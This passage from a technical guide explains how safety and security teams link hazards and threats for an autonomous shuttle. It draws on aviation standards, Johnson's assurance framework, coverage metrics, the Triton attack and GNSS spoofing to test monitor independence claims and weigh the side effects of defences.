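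Published threat records tend to lack the fields that safety engineers need. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, from November 2026, defines a threat record with six fields: function, asset, threat type, damage scenario, impact rating and the resulting security goal. The record has no field for a hazard, a monitor or an independence claim. The paper doesn't need those fields to derive access rules for factory networks, but a vehicle maker that adopted the record would have to add them.

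Even with matching fields, the teams need to mean the same thing by "function". The joint workflow by Pavlitska and colleagues deals with this by using one system definition for both the HARA and the TARA.

### The exchange in aviation

Aviation has a more formal arrangement, although it too is spread over several documents. Most have two numbers because two bodies publish matching versions. RTCA in the United States numbers its security documents with the prefix DO, and EUROCAE in Europe uses ED.

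The scope statement of ARP4761A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), explicitly excludes security threats. The matching security process, set out in DO-326A (also known as ED-202A) and its successors, covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", the industry's term for deliberate electronic interference with an aircraft.

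Fadiaw, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Process of Systems Engineering (SE) and Safety Analysis (SA) activities*, describe the safety steps, based on the previous edition of the guidelines. Torens, in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*, describes the security steps. Together they run roughly as follows:

1. Safety engineers go through the aircraft's functions, list the failure conditions and class each one by severity.
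2. They check the planned architecture against these failure conditions and set requirements, including requirements for monitoring and independence.
3. Security engineers make a preliminary risk assessment of the whole aircraft and then of each system, looking for interference that could make the aircraft unsafe.
4. The severity of the failure condition determines how much protection the design needs.
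5. Security engineers assess the systems and the aircraft again to verify that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Step 4 uses security assurance levels from 0 to 3, which come from a companion document, DO-356A. According to Torens, they correspond to the failure condition classes like this:

| Failure condition | Minimum security assurance level |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3, plus a second, independent security measure at level 2 |
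| Hazardous | 3 |
| Major | 2 |
| Minor | 1 |
| No safety effect | 0 |

Suppose an aircraft has two altitude displays that compare their readings and warn the pilots of any difference. The safety team classifies the same wrong altitude on both displays as catastrophic, and treats the two readings as independent in its calculation. It passes the failure condition, its classification and the independence requirement to the security team. The security team finds that mechanics load software into both displays from the same laptop, so someone who tampered with the laptop could falsify both readings. The design now needs two separate security measures, and the safety team must reconsider its independence requirement.

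Information passed from security back to safety is easier to lose than information passed the other way, because a safety engineer who works only from ARP4761A will find nothing in it about threats. The instructions for this exchange are in an appendix to the security standard DO-326A, which sets out each security activity, its inputs and outputs, and its dependencies on the safety assessment. Torens describes the appendix as covering activities and the documents they produce, so a company still has to decide how to record an individual link, such as the one between the laptop and the displays.

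Anyone setting up the exchange also has to check which editions apply:

| Document | Current edition | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4761A / ED-135 | December 2023 | Safety assessment |
| DO-326B / ED-202B | October 2024 (ED-202B) | Airworthiness security process |
| DO-356A / ED-203A | June 2018 (ED-203A) | Methods for the security process |
| ER-042 / RR-003 | July 2026 (ER-042) | Answers to questions about applying the two security documents |

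ED-202B, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), replaced the 2014 edition, ED-202A. But a regulator may not have recognised the newest edition. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026), an announcement on the website of the EU's aviation regulator, still gave ED-202A as the edition recognised in the EU's guidance on compliance. An aircraft maker should therefore agree on the edition with the authority before building a record around it.

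### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, which does not depend on any one industry's standards. It keeps safety and security separate and has the two disciplines exchange information at agreed times, called synchronisation points. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, they argue that no method for merging the two into a single process has caught on, because such methods are unrealistic for complex projects. One reason is that security teams are usually small and cannot attend every meeting a joint method requires.

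Johnson later developed the technical side into five steps:

1. The teams agree on shared goals, the meaning of terms and the synchronisation points.
2. Each team sets out its own process and records any gaps in it.
3. Each team sets out its own argument and the evidence for it.
4. The teams meet at the synchronisation points and link their results.
5. They update the links and arguments when something changes.

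In step 1, the two teams can define terms differently as long as each understands how the other's definitions relate to its own. Johnson encourages separate definitions of risk, for example, because the teams estimate likelihood differently.

Every link in step 4 has a source, a target and a label for the relationship. Johnson collected twelve common patterns from existing methods and standards. A vulnerability can "contribute to" a hazard, a security control can "conflict with" a safety requirement, and the harm that a failure would cause can "motivate" an attack. Teams need to respond differently depending on the label. If a firewall blocks a safety-related stop command, the teams have a conflict to resolve, and strengthening the firewall could make that conflict worse.

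Johnson also sorts links by how the cause produces the effect:

- **Linear:** one condition leads to the next. An altered update makes the shuttle miss a pedestrian.
- **Complex:** several conditions contribute. Someone has disabled the monitor, and then the perception software misses a pedestrian.
- **Emergent:** the effect arises from the whole situation, and nobody can assign it to any one condition. An ambulance arrives too late because shuttles have blocked several streets, although it could have got round any one of them.

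Johnson acknowledges that there are few, if any, documented ways of reasoning about emergent links. Teams may therefore be tempted to record these links as linear, which would hide what makes H4 dangerous.

The worked example is an insulin pump. A fault tree shows how the pump could deliver too much insulin, and one of its events is a malicious command. An attack tree shows how someone could issue that command and which defences are meant to prevent it. Johnson links the command in the fault tree to the same command in the attack tree. If someone finds a way past the defences, the teams can follow the link up the fault tree and see that the claim that the risk of excess insulin is adequately mitigated is no longer supported.

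In October 2016, three security weaknesses in the Animas OneTouch Ping insulin pump became public. Johnson concluded that two of them gave attackers new ways to send the malicious command. The link between hazard and threat would have shown the manufacturer which safety claim to re-examine, but not whether to repair the pumps, warn patients or order a recall. Johnson built the example afterwards, largely from published analyses, so it illustrates the method but does not show that a manufacturer using it would have reacted sooner.

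The rest of the evaluation is encouraging but limited. Johnson had no full-scale industrial project to try the framework on and tested parts of it in small case studies. In one, Johnson identified six useful synchronisation points in the safety process of a European railway signalling project. The project's head of safety found the analysis informative, but it still needed input from security specialists. In two others, independent researchers created the links after Johnson trained them. The nuclear inspectors mostly liked the framework, but warned that it could add work on small projects and that it depends on how well people communicate.

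Nobody in these studies compared a team that used the framework with one that did not. Johnson says such a comparison would be the ideal evidence, and that the central hypothesis, that the framework makes the joint argument more robust, still needs confirmation. A team could still easily adopt agreed synchronisation points without the rest of the framework. For the shuttle, sensible points would be after each new version of the hazard list or the threat list, and before every software release.

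### Tools that derive links

Entering every link by hand is slow, and software can propose many of them. *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, by Fockel, Schubert and colleagues from Fraunhofer IEM and BMW, describes a tool that starts from the results of a HARA and TARA. A safety engineer attaches each hazard to the software output that could cause it. A security engineer attaches each threat to a component or connection. The tool also needs a model of the messages each component should receive and send.

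Fixed rules then turn threats into faults. Tampering with a connection can produce a wrong value or an unexpected message, and blocking a connection makes a message go missing. The tool follows these faults through the system and builds a combined tree of faults and attacks. It lists the hazards that could follow from a given threat, and the combinations of faults and attacks that could cause a given hazard. It creates trace links from the tree back to the architecture and requirements, so engineers can see why each combination exists.

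Fockel and colleagues tried the analysis on two models of a system that drives a car on motorways. The smaller model had 9 components and gave 83 paths and 6 minimal cut sets. The larger had 19 components and gave 171 paths and 12 minimal cut sets. The analysis took less than four seconds, and industry experts judged the results correct and complete. But the researchers don't explain how the experts checked completeness, and they didn't compare the results with a manual analysis.

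Their own example suggests why engineers should check derived links. The car calculates its position separately from satellite data and from its sensors, then compares the two results. According to the tool's output, false satellite data can cause the hazard only if the sensor data is also wrong. However, the hazard includes the car suddenly receiving no trajectory, and a failed comparison ends the calculation without a result under the stated requirement. False satellite data alone might therefore leave the car without a trajectory, unless another requirement covers what happens after a failed comparison.

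Derived links can also be used to generate tests. Trentinaglia and colleagues generate tests from minimal cut sets. These tests refer back to the messages in the model, so the test software can select which signals to send normally and which to falsify or leave out. The test results fit into the evidence field of an entry. Trentinaglia and colleagues note that test engineers working without the system's designers have to make assumptions about its internal details.

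Like any search that starts from existing lists, these tools cannot find a hazard that is missing from the HARA.

### Coverage in both directions

Once the record exists, the teams can calculate how much of each list it covers. They need two figures:

- **Hazard coverage** = hazards with a mitigation for every linked threat ÷ all hazards on the list
- **Threat coverage** = safety-relevant threats linked to at least one hazard ÷ all safety-relevant threats on the list

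A hazard with no linked threats would pass the first test because it has no threats to mitigate. It should count as passing only if both owners have agreed on a written reason why no attack could cause it.

Suppose that a few months later, the shuttle's teams have linked threats to all four hazards and have a mitigation for each of those threats. Hazard coverage is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%. The security team has listed 15 threats that could injure someone, and 11 of them are linked to a hazard. Threat coverage is 11 ÷ 15, or 73%. If the safety case gave only the 100% figure, its readers would not know about the four unlinked threats.

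Coverage also depends on what the teams count. If the security team had decided that the four unlinked threats were not safety-relevant, threat coverage would have been 11 ÷ 11, or 100%, with no change to the shuttle. In *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, access rules cover 11 of the 13 security goals in scope, or 85%, but only 46% of the 24 goals in the full analysis. Limiting the scope can be reasonable, since network access rules cannot achieve every goal, but readers need both percentages to judge whether it is.

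For the shuttle, the denominator should include every threat with a severe or major safety impact, even if the security team has closed it as unlikely. A safety engineer should also read a sample of the threats that the security team marked as irrelevant to safety.

### Dealing with the four unlinked threats

Aircraft engineers have a similar problem with requirements that do not trace to a higher-level requirement. Under the industry's development guidelines, as Fadiaw and colleagues describe them, a reviewer decides whether such a requirement arose from a design decision, shows that a higher-level requirement is missing and needs adding, or is really an assumption that someone has to manage. An unlinked threat deserves the same review, because the gap may be in the hazard list, the link or the reasoning.

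The shuttle's teams go through the four threats together:

| Unlinked threat | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the doors while the shuttle is moving | No hazard involves the doors | Add H5: doors open while moving |
| Someone sends a false approval to drive round a parked van | H3 is close, but its safety goal is to stay in the lane, and the shuttle has to leave the lane to pass the van | Add H6: entering oncoming traffic on a wrong approval |
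| Someone interrupts the remote link while the shuttle is crossing a junction | H2 fits, but its rating assumes a collision from behind | Add the junction to H2 as a second situation, rate it and link the threat |
| Someone copies the shuttle's maintenance logs | Reading the logs does not change how the shuttle behaves | Leave the link empty and justify it |

Fourteen of the 15 threats now have a link, so threat coverage has risen to 93%. Hazard coverage has fallen from 100% the day before to 50%, although the shuttle is no more dangerous than it was then. Only H1, H3 and H4 still have a mitigation for every linked threat. H5 and H6 are new hazards, and H2 has a new threat with no mitigation.

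The threat without a link needs a justification that a reviewer can test. For the maintenance logs, it might read:

> This threat creates no hazard because the log service can send data out of the shuttle but cannot receive commands or change settings. Stolen logs could help someone plan another attack, but the threat list covers those attacks separately. This entry needs to be reopened if the log service becomes able to send anything to the shuttle. The safety owner and the security owner have agreed to this entry.

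The justification has to address what the vehicle would do, not how difficult the attack is. This one also includes the assumption that the log service works in one direction only, so the entry needs evidence for that, such as a test of the connection.

The teams should report justified empty links separately from real ones. The shuttle's figures would then read "14 linked, 1 justified, 0 open". If justifications counted as links, a team could reach 100% coverage by writing 15 of them.

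### Why two full scores do not prove completeness

If the teams mitigate everything that is still open and replace the empty link with a well-founded one, both figures reach 100%. The record could still be missing a hazard, because each figure compares one list with the other. For example, a false command to the depot charger might overheat a battery with people nearby. If neither team has thought about the charger, the threat and the hazard are both missing from the record and neither figure changes.

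The links may also be wrong. The teams could reach full threat coverage by linking every threat to H2, and the calculation would not show the error. To test for this, a reviewer can give a sample of threats to an engineer who hasn't seen the record, ask which hazards each threat could cause, and compare the answers with the recorded links.

Even a careful record describes only a model of the shuttle, which is why Johnson distinguishes modelled conditions from actual ones. Johnson also says it is hard to know how many of the interactions between safety and security an analysis has captured, and describes this as a universal problem that needs more empirical study. No published benchmark gives the number of links that a vehicle like the shuttle should have.

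The safety case can cite the two figures as evidence that the teams have worked through their lists. Claim 1.2, that the hazard list is complete, needs evidence from outside those lists, such as incidents on other vehicles or an analysis by people who have seen neither list.

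## Monitors and independence claims under attack

The shuttle's entry for H1 is open because a tampered update could defeat claim 1.1.2, that the monitor and the main software will not fail from the same cause. The evidence for that claim is a review of shared sensors, power supplies and code. This review is reasonable for accidental failures but leaves out keys, update services and maintenance laptops. The team needs to retest the claim against deliberate attacks, because the shuttle's calculated risk depends on it.

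### How a monitor lowers the calculated risk

Suppose the shuttle's main channel, which runs from the sensors through the planner to the brake command, fails dangerously about once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. The monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures. A hazardous event happens only when the main channel fails and the monitor misses it, so the engineers multiply the two figures:

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

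If a main channel fails once in 10,000 hours and its monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 failures, an uncaught failure occurs about once in 10 million hours. Engineers like monitors because neither part has to be extremely reliable. To show by testing that a main channel alone fails only once in 10 million hours, they would have to run it for tens of millions of hours, but a few thousand well-chosen tests can show that a monitor catches 999 failures in 1,000.

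The multiplication is valid only if the monitor does as well during real failures of the main channel as it did in the tests. Suppose heavy rain can cause both the main channel and the monitor to fail. If 1% of the main channel's failures happen in such rain, and the monitor misses half of those, its overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. Hazardous events are then about six times as frequent as the engineers calculated.

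### One key for both computers

An attacker could introduce a far larger error into the calculation than rain could. The shuttle's computers install an update only if it has a valid digital signature, which the company makes with a secret key. The company uses the same key for the main computer and the monitor, so anyone who gained control of the key could alter both.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 shuttles that each run 4,000 hours a year, or about 11 hours a day, and one such attack in ten years causes one hazardous event in each shuttle.

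| | Accidental failures | One attack through the shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-hours in ten years | 40 million | 40 million |
| Hazardous events in ten years | 4 | 1,000 |
| Events per vehicle-hour | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The attack produces 250 times as many events as the calculation predicts. A better monitor would hardly help, because missing only 1 failure in 10,000 would reduce accidental events from 4 to 0.4 in ten years but leave the 1,000 from the attack.

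Fleet size does not affect the hourly rate, because a fleet twice as large has twice the events in twice the hours. It does matter to the emergency services, who would have to deal with all the events at about the same time, which the hourly average does not show.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **One attack in ten years.** This figure is invented, and a real one would be hard to estimate because attackers choose when to act. But the attack would have to be as rare as once in 2,500 years before it added no more than the accidental failures do.
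- **Every shuttle installs the altered software and has one event.** If the company noticed and stopped the fleet after four events, the attack would add only 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- **Accidental failures are independent.** The rain example shows how the first column could be too low.
- **An event is equally dangerous in both columns.** A shuttle that fails to brake by accident may have nobody in front of it. An attacker might wait until somebody is there.

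The company can act on the second assumption by practising how to stop the fleet quickly, even though it may never know how likely an attack is.

### Testing a claim for shared attack routes

The key is only one thing that the two computers share. To find the others, the team can take each independence claim through five steps:

1. **Write the claim so that it could turn out to be false.** Name the two components, the failure that matters and the period in which both would have to fail. For claim 1.1.2, the failure is that neither component brakes for a person, and the period is one trip.
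2. **List what each component relies on, separately.** Include everything that can change it, stop it or feed it data, from the factory to the workshop. Ask the people who maintain it, since design drawings rarely show their laptops.
3. **Compare the lists, then look one step further back.** Two keys are no better than one if the same server stores both.
4. **For each shared item, suppose that someone controls it.** Ask whether both components could fail before anyone noticed. Leave aside how difficult the attack would be.
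5. **Link the item to every claim it threatens,** and enter the links in the interface record.

The list in step 2 should cover at least keys, update services, networks, time sources, sensors, suppliers and maintenance tools. For the shuttle, all seven turn out to be shared:

| Shared item | What someone who controlled it could cause | Claim threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Both computers run altered software | 1.1.2; shuttles break down independently |
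| Update service | Neither computer gets an urgent repair | 1.1.2; shuttles break down independently |
| Internal network | Neither the planner's brake command nor the monitor's stop command reaches the brakes | 1.1.2 |
| Time source (the satellite receiver) | Both computers discard fresh sensor readings because they look old | 1.1.2; shuttles break down independently |
| Lidar | The monitor detects nothing, and the main software has only the cameras | 1.1.2, in part |
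| Supplier of both operating systems | Both computers have the same hidden weakness | 1.1.2; shuttles break down independently |
| Maintenance laptop | A technician's visit alters both computers | 1.1.2, on the shuttles serviced |

The original review should have found the lidar and perhaps the operating system, but it had no reason to look at the other five.

The time source is the easiest to overlook, because engineers think of the satellite receiver as a way to find the shuttle's position. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, reports that interference with satellite navigation is affecting a growing number of aircraft and ground systems, including some that nobody had previously recognised as depending on satellite navigation. If aircraft makers can miss such a dependency, a shuttle company should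 not rely on its engineers' memory. Feeding the receiver a wrong time in a closed laboratory would provide better evidence.

A shared item does not always disprove the independence claim. Losing the lidar disables the monitor, but the main software still has its cameras, so the shuttle may still brake. The team should record what still works and check that it is enough, here by testing the shuttle on cameras alone. If the shuttle can't brake reliably without lidar, the main software and the monitor both depend on the same sensor, and the safety case was wrong to treat them as independent.

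### What common mode analysis adds

Aircraft engineers have a similar procedure for accidents, called common mode analysis. For each assumption of independence behind a serious failure condition, they go through a questionnaire of things that could defeat it, such as mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance. In the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, the aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada, the EU and the United States set out how to do this for development errors, meaning mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. The document does not cover attacks, but much of its method also applies to them.

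Aircraft manufacturers need two kinds of protection against errors. Minimisation makes errors less likely, for example through disciplined development, while tolerance lets the aircraft survive errors that still occur. Most work on key security is minimisation: the company locks the key away and limits who can use it. Giving the monitor a separate key, held by different people, is tolerance, because the theft of one key would leave the other computer intact.

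The team also tells engineers to record every place where one error could defeat independence, even if a defence already exists, and only then to assess the defences. This order would also help the shuttle's teams. An engineer who knows that the signing key is on a well-protected server may otherwise leave it off the list, and then nobody considers what happens if that protection fails.

The level of detail in the analysis also matters. If engineers treat all flight control computing as one function, they cannot see that the normal and backup modes depend on the same thing. Each filter or limiter looks simple when analysed individually, and engineers who work at that level miss errors in how the pieces work together. For the shuttle, "the software platform" would be too coarse an entry, because it does not list the key, the update service and the operating system separately.

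#### Functional independence, monitors and diversity

Functional independence means that two functions do different enough things that a mistake in the requirements for one is unlikely to appear in the other. Writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram does not count. The Certification Management Team recommends a backup that is simpler than the main function or uses fewer sensors. The shuttle's monitor fits this description well because it ignores lanes and routes and only checks whether something is in the way.

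The authorities accept monitors as protection against development errors, provided that the same error cannot affect the monitor or its response. The response is easy to forget. The shuttle's monitor has its own computer and software, but its stop command travels over the same network as the planner's commands. If that command cannot reach the brakes, the monitor cannot stop the shuttle even when it detects a pedestrian.

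Diversity means making two components different so that they do not contain the same mistake. The manufacturer has to state what differs, what remains the same and which errors the difference covers. For example, using two compilers, the tools that turn source code into a runnable program, protects against a faulty compiler but not against an error in the source code. Diversity gives less protection against attackers than against mistakes. The shuttle company could hire two firms to write the main software and the monitor in different languages for different processors, but if one key signs both, an attacker who obtains it could still replace both.

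#### Where attacks differ from errors

A development error lies dormant in the design until an unforeseen combination of conditions triggers it. An attacker can search for that combination and create it. This weakens an argument that the Certification Management Team allows in limited cases where no practical defence exists, namely that a component has flown for many hours in similar aircraft without trouble. Such a record is weak evidence that the component would withstand an attack. The Jeeps drove normally with a weakness in their radio software until two researchers went looking for it.

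Simplicity is a better argument, but the authorities accept it only where the manufacturer can fully test and analyse a component for all foreseeable conditions. A monitor that simple would also have fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit, although it could still accept a forged update.

Aviation has a precedent for including deliberate acts. The authorities compare common mode errors with "particular risks", events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and the detonation of an explosive device that can damage several supposedly separate systems at once. Designers keep critical systems apart so that one explosion is unlikely to destroy them all, and they have to justify the remaining risk where the airframe has no room for this. Separating the systems makes sense even without an estimate of how often people put bombs on aircraft.

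The authorities also keep development errors out of the probability calculation. Engineers may include these errors in a fault tree, but without assigning them probabilities. The shuttle's team should treat attacks the same way. The figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ is useful for showing that a shared key matters, but the team should not add it to 10⁻⁷ and report the total in the safety case, because one number comes from tests and the other from an assumption.

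### The monitor as a target: Triton

An attacker only needs to disable the monitor and wait for an ordinary failure, as in the mixed cut set for H1, rather than defeat both channels at once.

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such plants have a safety instrumented system, separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. The attackers used malware, now known as Triton or Trisis, written specifically for Schneider Electric's Triconex safety systems. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the plant's safety system monitored processes such as sulphur recovery and burner management. A malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas.

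The outcome was less severe. According to SecurityWeek, a US indictment accuses an employee of a Russian research institute and his co-conspirators of causing two emergency shutdowns at the plant. The FBI warned in *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (March 2022) that the group responsible was still targeting the energy sector.

One attack on a chemical plant is weak evidence of how often anyone will attack a shuttle's monitor, but it shows that someone was willing to write malware for a specialised safety device. It also shows why separating the safety system from the ordinary controls is not enough if attackers can reach the safety system too.

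In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues illustrate the problem using a takeaway coffee cup. The lid has a safeguard that prevents a spill if someone knocks the cup over. An attacker could damage the safeguard without the customer noticing, and the customer would go on handling the cup as if the safeguard still worked. They therefore argue that a design that copes with accidents may not cope with malice.

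For the shuttle, the important quantity is how long the monitor can be out of action before someone notices. While it is disabled, hazardous events happen at the main channel's rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, 1,000 times the calculated figure. If this lasts just 4 of a shuttle's 4,000 hours in a year, its calculated risk for that year doubles. For the whole fleet, the effect of an attack depends on how often the company tests the monitors:

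| Time until discovery | Hours driven by 1,000 shuttles | Expected hazardous events |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 11,000 | About 1 |
| One month | 333,000 | About 33 |
| One year | 4 million | About 400 |

A daily test is therefore valuable, but it can't rely on the monitor's own status report, because altered software can return the expected response. Staff could instead run the earlier dummy test, with the dummy hidden from the perception software, before each shuttle leaves the depot. An attacker might still make the monitor work properly in the depot but not on the road, so the company also needs a way to check which software is installed without relying on that software's own report.

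### The monitor as a cause of harm: false terrain warnings

A monitor has the power to interrupt normal operation. Someone who can deceive it can use that power without altering any software.

Airliners have a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and calls "PULL UP" if the aircraft is about to hit something. On many aircraft, the position comes from satellite navigation. Since 2022, pilots have increasingly encountered spoofing, in which someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals and the receiver calculates a false position. The system may then warn of terrain that is not near the aircraft.

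EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin from the EU's aviation regulator, describes false "PULL UP" warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control, which can take the aircraft into the path of another one. The bulletin adds that terrain warnings take priority over traffic warnings. This priority makes sense when the terrain danger is real, but after a false terrain warning, the crew may be responding to a danger that doesn't exist while a warning about real traffic is delayed.

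The same interference can cause the opposite failure. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists both false and missing "Pull up" calls among the possible effects, along with a shifted terrain display and errors in the aircraft's calculated position. The terrain warning is supposed to catch navigation errors, but a false satellite position can mislead both the navigation and the warning. The five-step test should find shared sensors of this kind.

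#### How often it happens

The official figures measure interference and don't count false warnings. EASA listed 49 flight information regions, the blocks into which authorities divide airspace, as the main ones affected in the 30 days to 25 November 2026. It marked ten of them for spoofing. To find interference, EASA looks for aircraft that report poor position quality and for pairs of positions too far apart for an aircraft to have flown between them in the time.

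IATA counts losses of the satellite signal in flight data from participating airlines:

| Year | Signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate has doubled since 2021, although it barely rose in the last year. A lost signal is more typical of jamming, which drowns out the satellites' signals, than of spoofing, so the table cannot show how false warnings have changed. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes a Honeywell manager who says EASA received reports of 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and that the true number is believed to be 50 times higher. If that is even roughly right, the number of reports is a poor measure of the risk.

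EASA does not currently consider the problem an "unsafe condition" that would justify mandatory measures, though it says this may change. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) concludes that individual technical solutions for all aircraft types are not possible in the short term. It includes plans for common procedures for airlines and air traffic control on handling false terrain warnings. These will be difficult to write, because crews who always obey the warnings may climb into traffic, but crews who have learned to doubt them may ignore a real one.

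#### The same problem on the shuttle

The shuttle has no crew to question a false obstacle detection, so the detection leads to H2. Similarly, a single wrong measurement could force the TIGARS golf cart to stop. The calculated rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour includes the monitor's effect in preventing H1 but not the stops the monitor causes.

The Certification Management Team asks manufacturers to consider loss of a function and wrong behaviour equally, and not to improve one at the expense of the other. The shuttle's team should therefore ask, for every monitor, what would happen if someone could trigger it at will. If the consequences would be serious, the team can require a second sensor to confirm the obstacle, or have the shuttle slow down before it stops. Both changes leave less room to brake for a real pedestrian, so the team has to rate them under H1 and H2 together.

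### Defences that bring new hazards

Separating the shared items listed, isolating them or protecting them with cryptography all help. But the Certification Management Team requires manufacturers to check new protections for side effects and to treat them as possible sources of error. The same rule makes sense for security.

#### Diversity

Giving the monitor its own key and its own update service would remove the most dangerous items from the shuttle's list. An attacker would then have to succeed twice. The two attempts are not independent, so it would be wrong to square the probability and turn one attack in ten years into one in a hundred. Whoever manages the first may have learned enough about the company to manage the second, particularly if the same people look after both keys.

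Updating the main software and the monitor separately can also make them incompatible. Suppose new main software brakes later and more smoothly, but the monitor still has its old limits. The monitor classifies the late braking as a failure and stops the shuttle in traffic. The company can prevent this by testing every combination of versions that could occur on the road and blocking the shuttle from leaving the depot with any other combination.

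#### Partitioning

Partitioning keeps programs that run on the same computer from interfering with each other. Drawing on aviation software guidance, Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, explains that programs could interfere through shared hardware such as memory and processors, through the data they exchange, or through one program's control of another. Without partitioning, one program could overwrite another's memory or use up the processor time the other needs.

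Kelly proposes a separate module of the safety case to argue that programs cannot interfere with each other in unintended ways. Engineers make this argument once, and the arguments for individual programs can rely on it. Intended connections need their own argument for each configuration, because partitioning does not stop a program from sending a wrong value over a channel it is allowed to use. A faulty unit can also flood a legitimate connection with messages.

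Relying on one argument for everything is efficient, but everything then depends on the same partitioning. In *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems*, Netkachova, Müller and colleagues examined a gateway that controls which data can pass between more and less trusted parts of an aircraft's systems. The gateway runs in partitions under a special operating system, and a configuration file determines which partitions can communicate. The operating system, the configuration file and all the applications are combined into a single file that the computer loads at startup. The safety case therefore needs claims that the configuration contains no route around the gateway and that nobody has altered the combined file. If the shuttle's team moved the monitor into a partition on the main computer to save money, a file like this would become another thing that could defeat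 claim 1.1.2.

#### Authenticated channels

On an authenticated channel, each message includes a cryptographic proof of where it came from, and the receiver rejects any message without a valid proof. This would stop false approvals from outside the control room and false brake commands on the shuttle's internal network.

Checking takes time, and at 40 km/h the shuttle covers 11 metres a second, so a delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.1 metres to its stopping distance. That may be acceptable, but the engineers have to include the delay in the braking calculation and measure it when the network is busy.

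Lockout is the more serious problem, because a receiver that rejects false messages will sometimes reject genuine ones. Keys usually have certificates that expire, so a shuttle whose clock is wrong may treat a valid certificate as expired. If the brakes then reject the monitor's stop command, the security check has caused H1. Without any check, however, anyone who gets onto the network can cause H2 by sending a stop command.

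The shuttle's team can avoid this choice by giving the monitor its own wire to the brakes. Nothing else uses the wire, so messages on it need no key or certificate, and the team can remove the shared network from the list for claim 1.1.2. Someone with physical access to the shuttle could still tamper with the wire, but only on one vehicle at a time.

Lockout can also affect the whole fleet. If a thief copies the signing key, the company will want to cancel it at once. But if the shuttles will not start with software signed by a cancelled key, cancelling it would immobilise every shuttle, which is H4. The teams need to decide in advance whether shuttles may finish their trips, how they will receive a new key and who can authorise this.

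#### When safety and security both need to win

Some conflicts depend on circumstances, so no fixed setting resolves them. Netkachova and colleagues describe how the aircraft gateway's rules might change. When the threat is high, the gateway could isolate the most safety-critical applications from everything else. The safety analysis would then have to show that the aircraft is still acceptably safe despite the crew's extra work. In an operational emergency, the gateway might have to relax its rules so that trusted people on the ground can send the pilots guidance. The security analysis would then have to show that something else counters the threats meanwhile.

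The hardest case is an emergency during an attack. Netkachova and colleagues call this case uncertain and suggest that it may need special measures, such as a manual override that lets messages through or one that shuts off everything inessential. They don't say who should control the override or how to choose between the two types.

On the shuttle, this could happen if the security system cut the remote link because of suspicious messages while the shuttle was stopped on a railway crossing. The control room would need a way to move it, but an attacker would want to use any override that lets staff bypass the shuttle's security checks. The teams should therefore limit the shuttle to walking pace under the override, require two people to approve its use, and enter the override in the interface record as a threat to H6 (entering oncoming traffic on a wrong approval).

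## Rating hazards that depend on an attacker

H6, in which the shuttle enters oncoming traffic on a wrong approval, still has no rating. The safety team can rate an honest mistake by control room staff by counting how often shuttles ask for approval, estimating how often staff get it wrong and observing how often a vehicle is coming the other way. If traffic is coming 5% of the time when a shuttle waits behind a parked van, only one mistaken approval in 20 puts anyone in danger. But an attacker who can see the road will wait for an oncoming vehicle, so the 5% doesn't apply to an attack.

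Attackers also make repeated attempts and adapt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failed ones. When the company blocks one route, an attacker can look for another, whereas replacing a worn brake pad does not make another part wear faster.

*Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment in Automotive Cyber Security*, a 2013 paper on adapting the ISO 26262 approach, argued that engineers could use hazard analysis procedures for threats if they extended them first. Several ways of extending them now exist, and they can produce very different results for the same threat.

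### Points for the effort an attack takes

ISO/SAE 21434 avoids frequencies altogether and asks how much effort an attack would take. Here is the false approval under the standard's points method, with invented assumptions:

| Factor | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months | 17 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the shuttle | Restricted information | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, because the link is always on | 0 |
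| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **26** |

That total means the attack has very low feasibility. Combined with a severe impact, this gives a risk value of 2 out of 5, so the security team closed the threat.

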